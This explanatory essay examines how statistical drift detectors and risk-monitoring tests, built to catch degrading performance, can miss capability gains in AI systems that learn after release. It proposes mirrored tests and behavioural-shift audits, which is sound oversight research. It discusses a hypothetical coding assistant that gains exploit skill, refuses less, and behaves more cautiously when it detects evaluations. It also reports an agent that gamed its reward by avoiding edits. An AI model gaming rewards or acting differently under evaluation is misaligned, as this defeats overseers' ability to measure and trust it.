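# Why drift detectors built for performance degradation may miss capability gains

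## How deployed models are monitored, and what a capability gain is

A drift detector is a statistical procedure that warns the operator of a machine-learning model when the data reaching the model, or the correct outputs for that data, have changed since training. Companies run these detectors alongside models that score loans, read medical scans or choose advertisements. The detectors were developed for models that stay fixed after release while the world changes, so they are designed to catch declining performance. Some newer AI systems change after release. They keep notes on past work and save procedures that succeeded, and in a few products the developers adjust the model every few hours based on users' reactions. Such a system can become good at something after its last safety test, possibly something that nobody measures. Whether the usual detectors would register this depends on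 what they take as input and on what counts as an improvement.

### The loop, and why models go stale

A model is a mathematical function whose parameters (in a neural network, the weights) a developer fits to examples. The developer measures the model's accuracy on examples held back from training, then releases it. An operator then monitors the model in use and retrains it on newer data when something looks wrong. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2020) describes this process from the operator's side. Its first requirement is that performance must not degrade in live use. A good score on held-back examples doesn't guarantee good performance on real requests, and a team that can't detect a decline will keep running a stale model. The paper describes drift detection as the team's signal to retrain.

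A model can become "stale" without changing itself, because the data it receives changes. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by a working group that the UK medicines regulator convened, describes a case from breast screening. A routine software update to mammography equipment slightly altered the images it produced, and the unchanged AI system reading them then sent three times as many women for further examination.

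What a detector can pick up depends on the kind of drift. The mammography case is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), which statisticians call covariate drift. Concept drift is a change in P(y|X), the relation between the inputs X and the correct answers y. For example, when doctors revise the blood-sugar threshold for diabetes, the same test result can lead to a different diagnosis, and a model trained on the old threshold is wrong about patients it used to get right. Rotalinti and colleagues also list target drift, a change in how common each answer is, as when the pandemic raised the rate of pneumonia.

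They classify concept drift as a form of "model drift" and count a manufacturer's change to the decision threshold as an instance. This usage causes problems when the model itself changes, so it is better to have a separate term for changes in the model and to keep "drift" for changes over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers.

### Four things an operator can read

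The inputs are the easiest to get because the operator already has them. The standard method is a two-sample test, which checks whether a recent batch of inputs and a reference batch could come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature at a time by finding the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For images or text, Klaise and colleagues recommend compressing each input into a shorter vector and then applying a test that handles many dimensions at once, such as maximum mean discrepancy. Related measures include the population stability index, which compares how two samples spread over the same bins, and embedding drift, which tracks the numerical vectors that represent texts or images.

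Monitoring a model's outputs does not require labels either, because the same distance measures can be applied to its predictions. If a fraud model that used to flag one payment in a hundred starts to flag four, something has changed, but the count alone is not enough to identify what.

Errors on labelled cases are the most direct evidence of how well a deployed model is performing. Once the correct answers arrive, the operator can compute metrics such as accuracy and sensitivity, and error-rate detectors can flag a rise in errors over time. Labels are harder to get for some tasks than others. An advertising system records almost at once whether someone clicked, whereas labelling even a small sample of medical images takes specialists' time, and the specialists disagree with one another.

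When labels are missing, the operator can use label-free accuracy estimation, which infers how often a model is right from its outputs, for instance from how confident they are. In 2020 Klaise and colleagues named the link between label-free measures and actual performance as one of the main open research topics in the field.

Each reading is ambiguous. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a drop in accuracy does not establish concept drift, because a shift in the inputs or in the prevalence of a disease can produce the same drop. The inputs can also change a good deal without making the model worse. All four readings come from traffic, meaning the requests that users happened to send and what the model did with them.

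### Risk, capability and capability gain

The quantity behind most of this monitoring is risk, the model's expected loss on a given distribution of tasks. In symbols, the risk at time *t* is

R*ₜ* = E[ℓ(f*ₜ*(X), y)], where the pair (X, y) comes from the distribution P*ₜ*.

Here f*ₜ* is the model and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is the error rate. Classical monitoring assumes that f stays the same, so any change in risk must come from drift in P*ₜ* or from noise in the sample. In a system that learns after release, f also changes, and risk can fall without drift.

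Capability is what a system can do when someone uses it well, rather than what it does in ordinary use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026) distinguishes capabilities in this sense from propensities, which are what a system tends to do under given conditions, such as how readily it refuses a request. An assistant that stops refusing dangerous requests may have become more harmful without becoming more capable. A capability gain is an increase, since the last test, in what a deployed system can do.

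Risk is an average that weights each task by how often it comes up, while capability does not depend on that frequency. Suppose that one in ten thousand requests to a coding assistant asks for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. If the assistant's success rate on those requests rises from 5% to 60%, its overall error rate falls by about 0.0055 percentage points, too little for any operator to distinguish from weekly noise. If nobody asks for an exploit, the error rate does not change at all.

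Monitored tasks are those on which an operator tracks results, and unmonitored tasks are any others someone could give the system. A deployed system can then change in four ways.

| | The system got worse | The system got better |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitored task** | Errors rise, the alarm goes off, the operator retrains. The usual tools were built for this cell. | Errors fall. The figures record it, but as a rule nobody has set an alarm for good news. |
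| **Unmonitored task** | No figures exist. Users may complain. | No figures exist, and users have no reason to complain. |

Detectors that monitor inputs or outputs do not fit neatly into one cell, since they respond to changes in the data whether performance improves or declines. Their purpose still belongs in the top-left cell. Klaise and colleagues want them to flag when requests diverge from the training data and predictions "become unreliable".

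The bottom row is nearly empty for a system that reads mammograms, because the system has one task and the hospital tracks it. But most of the tasks users could give a general-purpose assistant fall in that row.

### How a released system can go on learning

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by which parts of them change with experience. They describe everything that can influence the next reply as an internal state, which may include earlier messages, stored notes and the weights, and they treat each reply as a draw from a probability distribution that depends on this state and the current input. In a frozen system the state never changes, so the same question gets the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. This is why a test before release can describe the product after release.

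In-context learning changes a deployed system the least. The system accumulates information during a session in its context window (the text a model takes in when it produces a reply) and loses it when the session ends. Storage-based learning leaves the weights unchanged but adds an external store, such as a memory file or a searchable collection of documents, that the system can write to and consult in later sessions. Parameter-based learning uses experience after release to make lasting changes to the weights or to the architecture of the agent built around them.

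A product may well use all of these levels together. Here, a learning system is a deployed AI system that adapts through any of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude fine-tuning that a user starts deliberately and new versions that a developer releases, because neither is continuous or automatic.

Learning can also happen centrally, for one model that everyone uses, or separately for each user. When it happens separately, a single tested version (the weights, memory and tools as they stood at the last safety assessment) turns into many systems that grow apart. The levels also differ in how easily an operator can undo what the system has learned. An operator can delete a line from a memory file. Once experience has spread across the weights, according to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026), its scope is hard to locate, and deleting or expiring a single record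 is much harder than in an external store.

Storage can amount to a capability gain under the definition above, even if the underlying model has not improved, because the thing under test is the whole system, and a system with good notes may finish tasks that the bare model fails. It is less certain that this happens in practice. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* states that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, and that putting old records back in front of a model does not guarantee better behaviour. The presence of a memory feature therefore shows only that a gain is possible.

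### CodeBot

The clearest picture of the worrying case is a thought experiment in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (7 January 2026). Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the post as the work of their co-author Fazl Barez, a senior researcher who leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* page.

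Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. In tests before release, it refuses to write malware, shows limited ability to help exploit known vulnerabilities and gives suitable warnings when it does, and writes secure code by default. CodeBot passes, and after release its weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

Over the next six months, some of those users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities as part of their job. CodeBot learns exploitation techniques from its interactions with them, though nobody attacked it or intended this result. The evaluators' finding of limited ability is now out of date.

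The post also describes two related scenarios. In one, users push back on refusals ("I'm a security professional"), most of them turn out to be legitimate, and CodeBot refuses less and less. This change in propensity would make the gain in exploitation skill easier for others to reach. In the other, CodeBot learns to recognise the formal, systematic style of an evaluation and behaves more cautiously in response, so a later test would understate what it does elsewhere.

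The post reports no case of this happening to a real product. The mechanism it describes assumes that a model gains usable skill from conversations with experts, but the learning signal may be little more than whether a user kept a piece of code. Pacchiardi and colleagues give a near-identical example, in which a system grows fluent in exploits while helping a security researcher. They call such changes plausible, based on analogies. One is the finding that including code in a model's original training data improves its reasoning in ordinary language. This shows ability spreading from one domain to another, but during bulk training, which is very different from learning from small amounts of user feedback.

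Barez states that CodeBot learns through changes to its weights, not through memory or document retrieval. But the same gain could plausibly come through the simpler route of memory. If an assistant saves a security tester's routine as a reusable procedure, it can then use that routine for anyone with access to the saved procedures.

### What was in use by autumn 2026

Storage-based learning is now an ordinary product feature. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT gained saved memories in 2024, a process called "dreaming" in 2025, and a new version, Dreaming V3, in 2026. iClarified's *OpenAI Launches Dreaming V3 Memory System for ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Dreaming V3 began reaching users on 4 June and uses a background process to learn from past conversations. Anthropic also has a feature called "dreaming" for its hosted agents, which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 6 May. It runs on a schedule,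 reviewing earlier sessions, extracting patterns and tidying the agent's memory. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) calls it a research preview and gives its purpose as "so agents improve over time". Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that several agents can share one store, so one agent can use what another has written.

Coding assistants, the products most similar to CodeBot, have also added memory. GitHub (2026) opened Copilot's memory to all paying customers on 15 January, as a preview in which notes about a code repository expire after 28 days. By 4 March, it was on by default for individual subscribers (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). It was still a preview on 26 May, when GitHub added an off switch for whole repositories (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*,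 2026). Claude Code writes itself notes from users' corrections and loads them at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's documentation. OpenAI's Codex carries workflows and known pitfalls from one thread to the next, but only for users who enable the feature (OpenAI, *Memories*).

Skill files go a step beyond notes. A skill is a saved set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *Computer History and the Ambient Memory Pipeline*, a practitioner's blog post (Vaughan, 2026), describes Computer History, an optional feature that OpenAI released on 13 August. It records what a user does across applications on a Mac and turns the record into memory files. In a September post, Vaughan (2026) added that when the feature detects a repeated workflow, it suggests saving it as a Codex skill. The learning is not fully automatic, because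 the user still has to ask for the skill, but it draws on the user's own expertise, as CodeBot's learning did.

Weight updates from live use are rarer. Barez wrote in January that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and might be some way off. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic have described since then rely on stored notes and files. Neither company appears to have announced that it updates its flagship models' weights from live use, though this is weak evidence about what they do internally. By contrast, Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory, an 18-person startup, has a platform that automatically retrains open models on feedback from customers' applications. It names the legal-software firm Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among Trajectory's clients. The founders stress that people stay in control of the training.

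Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published the fullest account. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains the training signal with a simplified scheme that gives a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for making no suggestion. Under that scheme, making a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Rolling out new weights and collecting data for the next round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

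*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 26 March 2026) extends the method to Composer, Cursor's commercial coding agent, with a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as often as every five hours. Composer uses the same mechanism as CodeBot, but its weights change in batches, which leaves a short time for testing between versions.

In its own post, the vendor admits that Composer at one stage learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write, and its editing rate began to fall. The team caught this because it tracked that rate. Before each release, the team also runs the new checkpoint through its test suites to make sure there are "no significant regressions". The post describes no test for new abilities.

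## The view that only a rise in errors should raise an alarm

Cursor ships a new version of Composer if its test suites show no significant regressions. Most research on drift detection follows the same rule, raising an alarm when a model gets worse but not when it gets better. Several of the researchers who built drift detectors considered an alarm for improvement and decided it would do more harm than good.

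### Why a detector might ignore good news

An alarm is worth having if somebody will act differently because of it. When a deployed model gets worse, its operator can retrain it, return to an older version or pass the decisions to people. None of these makes sense when errors fall. Retraining a model that has improved costs money and may well undo the improvement.

The argument for raising an alarm only when errors rise is nearly conclusive for a model that stays fixed, because its error rate can only fall through easier cases or a lucky sample. If a hospital's fixed model for reading mammograms makes fewer mistakes in March than in February, it has no new skill, and the hospital has no reason to test it again.

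Needless alarms also cause delays and can add substantially to the cost of running a model, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) warn in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, estimate the cost of checking a hypothetical classifier for hate speech on Twitter, where users then posted about 500 million tweets a day. Paying crowd workers a dollar per fifty tweets to label half a percent of them would cost $50,000 a day and occupy about 350 people for twelve hours. Sethi and Kantardzic also warn that experts who keep investigating false alarms get annoyed and stop trusting the detector, and that in computer security an attacker could trigger alarms on purpose to run up the labelling bill or influence what the model learns next.

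Watching for gains also makes losses harder to detect. Any test allows some chance of a false alarm, say 5%, and an operator who wants to watch for both gains and losses without raising that total has to split it between them. In the simplest confidence bounds, the number of cases needed to confirm a given change is proportional to the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of a false alarm. Cutting the share for losses from 5% to 2.5% therefore means collecting about 23% more labelled cases to catch the same decline. A hospital that pays radiologists for those labels would be spending more to detect gains it doesn't intend to act on.

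### The Drift Detection Method, step by step

The best-known detector of this kind is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004) introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*. Unlike most of the monitoring that companies do, it assumes a model that keeps learning. Labelled examples arrive one at a time. The model predicts an answer, receives the correct one and updates itself. DDM tracks the errors along the way. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*, give its rules:

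1. After *t* cases, compute the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/t).
2. If p + s is lower than at any earlier point, store the current values as pₘᵢₙ and sₘᵢₙ.
3. If p + s reaches pₘᵢₙ + 2sₘᵢₙ, issue a warning.
4. If p + s reaches pₘᵢₙ + 3sₘᵢₙ, declare drift and reset the stored values.

At the warning, DDM starts to build a replacement model from the newest examples. If the drift level follows, the replacement takes over.

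DDM's rules rest on a premise from "probably approximately correct" learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. If the examples keep coming from the same distribution, a learner's error rate should fall or stay level as it sees more of them. A rising error rate therefore means that something about the examples must have changed. A falling error rate is consistent with the premise, and DDM has no rule for it.

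An alarm for improvement would be counterproductive in DDM, which responds to drift by discarding the current model and training a new one on recent cases. If DDM did this when errors fell, it would replace an improving model with one trained on far fewer cases.

To see how the rules treat a gain, suppose a model gets 10% of its first 1,000 cases wrong, then 5% of the next 1,000, and then goes back to 10%. The figures below are calculated from these exact rates, without random variation.

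| Cases so far | Error rate in the latest stretch | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.00% | 0.95% | 10.95% | DDM stores these values as the minimum |
| 2,000 | 5% | 7.50% | 0.59% | 8.09% | No alarm; the stored minimum drops |
| about 2,700 | 10% | 8.15% | 0.53% | 8.68% | Warning |
| about 4,290 | 10% | 8.83% | 0.43% | 9.27% | Drift |

The model halved its error rate and DDM raised no alarm. DDM recorded the gain only as a lower stored minimum, which sets the warning level at 8.68% and the drift level at 9.27%. When errors return to 10%, DDM issues a warning after about 700 more cases and a drift alarm after roughly 2,290. A model with a 10% error rate throughout would never have triggered either. So an operator who reads only the alarms would learn that the model had lost an ability, but not that it had gained one.

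The alarm is slow because p averages over every case since the last reset, including the period when errors were low. If errors had settled at 9% instead of 10%, the model would have lost most of its gain, but DDM would have stayed at the warning level indefinitely because p + s would never reach the alarm threshold of 9.27%.

### DDM's relatives

Later researchers tried to make DDM faster and more sensitive to gradual change, but their methods mostly still raised alarms only when errors rose. The Early Drift Detection Method measures the average number of cases from one error to the next, which is ten at a 10% error rate and twenty at 5%. It stores the highest value it has seen for this average plus two standard deviations, warns when the current value falls below 95% of that maximum, and declares drift below 90%. Longer gaps between errors raise the stored value without triggering an alarm.

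The Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method compares accuracy in a sliding window of recent cases with the highest accuracy of any earlier window. DDM loses sensitivity after a long time without drift, as in the worked example, so the Reactive Drift Detection Method periodically drops the oldest cases. In *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, a survey of detectors that track performance, Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) describe this family as signalling drift when the model's performance declines.

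An older method makes the choice of direction visible in a single symbol. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and came out of industrial quality control. It keeps a running total g, which changes with every case:

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − δ)

Here xₜ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and δ is the error rate that the operator will accept. CUSUM raises an alarm when the running total g passes a threshold. If the operator accepts 12% errors and the model makes 5%, each case lowers the total by 0.07 on average. But the "max" stops the total at zero, where it stays however good the model becomes. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that replacing "max" with "min" reverses the test. They suggest the reversed version for people who track accuracy instead of errors, so it too is meant to catch a decline.

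### Comparing live errors with the tested version

DDM compares a model with its own best period. The test that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose compares it with its results before release, which is closer to what a safety assessor would want. Call the model's risk on the distribution it was tested on R₀, and its risk on live data R. The operator picks a tolerance ε, for example five percentage points of error, and the test decides between two hypotheses:

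H₀: R ≤ R₀ + ε

H₁: R > R₀ + ε

The test retains H₀ until the evidence against it is strong enough. Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift benign if it lowers the risk or raises it by less than the tolerance. H₀ therefore covers both a model whose error rate has fallen from 10% to 1% and a model that has not changed, and the test is working correctly if it raises no alarm for either.

Neither risk is known exactly, so the test uses confidence bounds. From a sample of labelled cases set aside before release, the developer computes U₀, a value that R₀ is very unlikely to exceed. From the live cases that have labels, the operator computes Lₜ, a value that R is very unlikely to be below, and updates it as labels arrive. The alarm goes off the first time that

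Lₜ > U₀ + ε.

The detector raises an alarm only if the gap between the two risks remains after accounting for uncertainty about both. Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds.

The technical achievement here is the word "ever", which means the error limit holds however often someone checks. An ordinary statistical test is valid if someone fixes the sample size in advance and checks once. Operators check all the time, and each check is another chance to mistake noise for a real change. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this by drawing sequences of zeros and ones and recomputing an ordinary lower bound, which should fail 10% of the time, as the data came in. At any single sample size it failed about as often as it should, but under continuous checking its failure rate soon rose above 10%.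 The bounds in their own test, which hold at every moment simultaneously, stayed within the limit.

Their experiments give good reason to ignore harmless change. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits they had blurred, crossed with zigzags or moved off centre. All of these changes are visible, and a detector that monitors input distributions could correctly flag them all as different. But only the off-centre digits consistently raised errors by more than the tolerance. In a test on photographs with artificial fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

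For live data that keep changing, the test replaces R with the running risk, the average expected loss over all cases since monitoring began. That works well for its purpose, but the test doesn't report improvements, and an improvement delays the alarm if the system later gets worse. Suppose the tested error rate was 10% and the tolerance is five points, so the running risk must pass 15% to raise an alarm. If the system makes 10% errors for 1,000 cases and then 20%, the running risk reaches 15% after another 1,000 cases. If the system had instead improved to 5% for the first 1,000 cases, reaching 15% would take another 2,000.

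The choice of baseline also matters. In the DDM example, errors go from 10% to 5% and back to 10%. This test would raise no alarm at any point, because errors never exceed the rate the developer measured when testing the model. DDM would flag the return to 10% as drift. Comparing with the tested version is more useful to a safety assessor, but this test still ignores the fall in errors to 5%.

### Cutting the cost of labels

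The test needs correct answers for live cases, but these labels are often scarce. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same hypotheses but needs fewer labels. Its method has a second model guess the answers for unlabelled cases and uses the few labelled cases to correct for that model's mistakes.

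To get the estimate, the operator scores the deployed model against the guessed answers on the unlabelled cases, adds its score against the true answers on the labelled cases, and subtracts its score against the guessed answers on those same labelled cases. If the model's error rate is 8% by the guesses on unlabelled cases, and 9% by the true answers and 6% by the guesses on labelled cases, the estimate is 8 + 9 − 6 = 11%. The method uses past data to adjust a weight on the two guess-based terms, which controls how much the guesses count. The estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are, but bad guesses make it noisier, which delays the alarm.

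Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled cases at each time step. In one experiment they added increasing noise to images. In another they had a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answer questions, and from step 200 they introduced harder questions that a larger model from the same family had failed.

| Experiment | True risk passes the limit | Alarm using labels only | Alarm using labels and guesses |
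|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | step 600 | about step 800 | about step 760 |
| Question answering | step 280 | about step 530 | about step 500 |

The delay shrinks by a fifth in the image experiment and by about an eighth in the other. That reduction is modest, given that the method processes sixteen times as many cases. A rival test that needs no labels raised no alarm in the image experiment. A better guesser helps more. In question answering, the average alarm came at about step 509 with a small open model as the guesser and at about step 450 with GPT-4.1. False alarms stayed under the 15% limit set for that check. The main experiments used a looser default limit of 25%, which many operators would find hard to accept.

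In every experiment where an alarm was the correct result, the model was getting worse, because the hypotheses don't treat improvement as a separate case. The risk estimate is as accurate when risk falls as when it rises, so an operator who wanted to watch for gains could use it unchanged.

### Does a fall in errors count as drift?

Surveys differ on whether a fall in errors should also raise an alarm. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, write that detectors based on error rates raise an alarm when "an increase or decrease of the error rate" is statistically significant. But the same survey, co-written by Gama, who developed DDM, describes DDM as a check on whether errors have increased. Bayram and colleagues mention only degradation. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, a comparison of fifteen detectors, also give a significant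 rise in errors as the sign of drift.

All of them define drift as a change in the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers, whether it makes a model's task harder or easier. Pesaranghader and colleagues note that the same change can raise the errors of one type of classifier and lower those of another. In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that a change in how common each answer is could help or hurt a model, depending on the mix it had trained on. DDM therefore misses some of what the field defines as drift, and its defenders accept this because they care only about the damage drift causes.

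Neither camp discusses systems that change themselves, whose errors can fall without any drift. For such a system, treating every fall in errors as drift would alert the operator but give the wrong explanation.

### ADWIN, which compares in both directions

ADWIN, a widely used detector that Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) presented in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, responds to improvement as well as decline. It keeps a window of recent results and compares the averages of the older and newer parts for every way of cutting the window in two. If the averages differ by more than a threshold in either direction, ADWIN drops the oldest results and reports a change. The window grows while nothing changes, which makes smaller changes detectable. The user doesn't have to guess in advance how fast things will change.

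The comparison uses the absolute difference between the averages, so a fall from 10% to 5% counts as much as a rise from 5% to 10%. But the comparison needs a lot of data. Pesaranghader and colleagues give the threshold as √(ln(4n/δ)/(2m)), where n is the size of the window, m is the harmonic mean of the sizes of its two parts and δ is the confidence setting. With δ at 5% and 1,000 cases in each part, the averages must differ by about 7.7 points. The five-point improvement in the DDM example, over the same number of cases, would be missed. Detecting it would take about 2,600 cases in each part. Versions that take the variance of the results into account can react sooner.

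ADWIN reports that an average has changed, and the program using it determines what happens next. *skmultiflow.drift detection.ADWIN*, the documentation for the Python data-stream library scikit-multiflow, explains that the library's learners feed the detector a 0 for each wrong prediction and a 1 for each correct one. With that coding, improvement raises the average and can trigger a report like any other change. The report doesn't give the direction of the change, so the program has to compare the old and new averages to find it.

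A programmer has a good reason to discard a detector's reports of improvement. ADWIN bagging, for example, keeps a committee of classifiers and uses ADWIN to decide when to remove one that is underperforming. If the program acted on every report, it could remove a classifier because it had improved. Comparing the averages before and after the change takes one line of code, which makes a two-sided detector one-sided. An operator who wants to hear about gains should therefore check the surrounding code, since the detector's name doesn't show whether that code discards them.

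### Turning the test around

The case for ignoring improvement assumes that nobody would do anything about it. With a learning system, somebody would: the person who certified it on the basis of what it couldn't do. The evaluators who found that CodeBot had limited skill with exploits would want to know if the skill grew, and their response would be a new assessment, not retraining. The obvious repair is to run the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas in the other direction as well:

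H₀: R ≥ R₀ − ε

H₁: R < R₀ − ε

Now H₀ covers a system that has stayed the same, got worse or improved by no more than the tolerance ε, and an alarm means that errors have fallen by more than ε. The operator needs a lower bound on the tested risk, L₀, and an upper bound on the live risk, Uₜ, and raises the alarm when Uₜ < L₀ − ε. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the operator can replace it with 1 minus the loss, so that each correct answer counts as 1 and each error as 0. Running the original test on this reversed loss gives the mirrored test, with the same guarantee against false alarms.

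The mirrored test, which raises an alarm when errors fall, would fill one gap in present practice by catching improvements on monitored tasks. It might be enough for a narrow product. If a system for reading scans starts making half as many errors after an update, its maker ought to find out why, and the alarm would prompt them to look.

Raising an alarm on improvement would also bring back the needless alarms. Developers who update a model from live use are trying to improve it, so the test would go off whenever they succeeded. The acceptance rate of Cursor's Tab model rose after retraining, which would have set off an alarm on that rate. But the model also made fewer suggestions, so the rise may reflect better judgement about when to offer one more than greater skill at programming. Easier requests would also set off the alarm. An operator who has kept a copy of the tested version can rule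 that out by running both versions on the same recent requests, but this requires labelling two sets of answers.

A bigger problem is that the test depends entirely on the loss the operator chose to track. When the coding assistant in the earlier example becomes good at exploits, its overall error rate barely changes because so few requests are for exploits. With a tolerance of one point, the change is about 180 times too small to count, and lowering the tolerance that far would flood the operator with alarms about trivial gains elsewhere.

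Splitting the loss by task type helps up to a point. Linear Four Rates, a drift detector for classifiers, does something similar. It tracks four rates calculated from true and false positives and negatives, because the most common class dominates overall accuracy. An operator could likewise run one mirrored test for each type of task, but somebody has to think of the type beforehand, collect cases of it and know the right answers. For dangerous skills, that amounts to testing the capability directly rather than monitoring traffic.

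The other limit is that an error rate can't go below zero, so a system that makes 2% errors can improve by at most two points. With the five-point tolerance that Podkopaev and Ramdas use in their simulations, the alarm would require an error rate below minus 3%, so it could never go off. A one-point tolerance makes an alarm possible in principle. But suppose the 2% comes from 20 errors in 1,000 test cases. Allowing for uncertainty, the lower bound on the error rate in testing is about 1.3%, and subtracting the tolerance leaves about 0.3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the live error rate is lower than that would take about 1,100 labelled cases without a mistake, and more if the operator checks continuously.

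A relative tolerance is easier to meet. Podkopaev and Ramdas include one in their original test, and in the mirrored version it could raise an alarm when errors fall by a third, say from 2% to 1.3%. But the test would still measure progress only on tasks that the system had nearly mastered before release. Developers tend to release a product once it does its everyday work well, so the error rate has the least room to fall on that work. An assistant that already completes 98% of routine coding requests can become much better at finding flaws in other people's software, but its error rate on the routine requests can fall by at most two percentage points.

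## The view that any large departure from the tested version should prompt a retest

Running an error-rate test in both directions still requires someone to choose in advance which tasks to score. Another view holds that this choice is unnecessary, because a safety assessment describes one particular system and no longer applies once the system in use stops behaving like the tested version, whatever the change was. On this view, the operator only has to measure how far the system's behavior has departed from the tested version and retest it when the difference is too large.

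### Why the kind of change might not matter

An operator can compare the current system with the tested version without listing everything a general-purpose assistant might learn, which nobody could do. The operator needs only a copy of the tested version or a record of its answers. The comparison would also detect a change in propensity. Barez points out that a model's refusal training is stored in the same weights that learning from users would rewrite, with no barrier between them. One alarm could therefore cover both the CodeBot that has become good at exploits and the CodeBot that refuses less often.

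Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices already treat change itself as a danger. Drawing on their practice, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that evidence about one version of a product guarantees nothing about the next unless somebody controls and tests the change. It cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty configuration update to a security product crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Requiring every update to pass a test would not have depended on anyone predicting that fault.

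Another argument for this view is economic. A full capability assessment is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to run a cheap comparison often and use it to decide when a full assessment is due. How well this works depends on how often the comparison raises a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review of a single safety case, and that did not include running any evaluations.

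### Drift bounds, and the distance they leave open

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 post, which introduced CodeBot, contains the plainest version of this idea, which Barez calls "drift bounds". Regulators would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, and a model that exceeded the limit would automatically go back for evaluation. Here "drift" means a change in the model, not in the data. The post also raises the problem that a continuously learning model has no clear point at which it becomes a new version, whether after a million interactions or ten million, and a bound would set one.

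Barez says none of his proposals is fully developed, and his post leaves out the central part of this one, the distance to use. A regulator's choice of distance would determine what the rule could catch.

The distance between two sets of weights is easy to compute but is a poor measure of ability. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes many weights without changing the outputs. An assistant that learns only by saving notes would stay at distance zero from the tested version, even if the notes let it finish tasks that version failed.

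A distance measure could also compare users' current requests with their earlier ones, but that would track changes in the requests rather than in the system. Barez hopes for a check on the model's internals. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that implement refusal, an operator could verify after each update that they were still there. He adds that the tools for this do not exist yet. Even if they did, they would show that a known mechanism had survived, but the check would not cover new skills.

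The strongest candidate for measuring departure is how much the current system's answers differ from the tested version's when the operator sends both the same fixed set of prompts. This measure uses only the answers, so it covers changes to weights, memory and tools alike. Since the prompts are the same, any difference must come from a change in the system or from the randomness with which language models choose their words.

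### Betting on scored answers

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test of this kind for two sorts of user. One is a company that keeps fine-tuning a model after it has passed its safety evaluation. The other is a regulator that certified a model and can now reach it only by sending it prompts. The test works one prompt at a time:

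1. Send the prompt to the tested version and to the current one.
2. Score both answers between 0 and 1 with an automatic scorer, for example one that rates how toxic a text is. Call the scores b and b′.
3. Place a bet on the difference, using a small neural network φ that has trained only on earlier prompts. It turns each score into a number between −½ and ½.
4. Multiply the stake, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
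5. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm limit of 5%.

If the scores of both versions have the same distribution, no betting rule can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, however often the operator checks. If the distributions differ, the network learns where they differ, and the stake compounds. If its bets earn 3% per prompt, the stake reaches 20 after about 100 prompts. The tolerance reduces the gain from each bet. At ε = 0.0072, a value from one of the experiments, the same bets would need about 134 prompts. Once the two versions differ by less than the tolerance, this reduction is at least as large as the expected gain, so the stake no longer grows on average.

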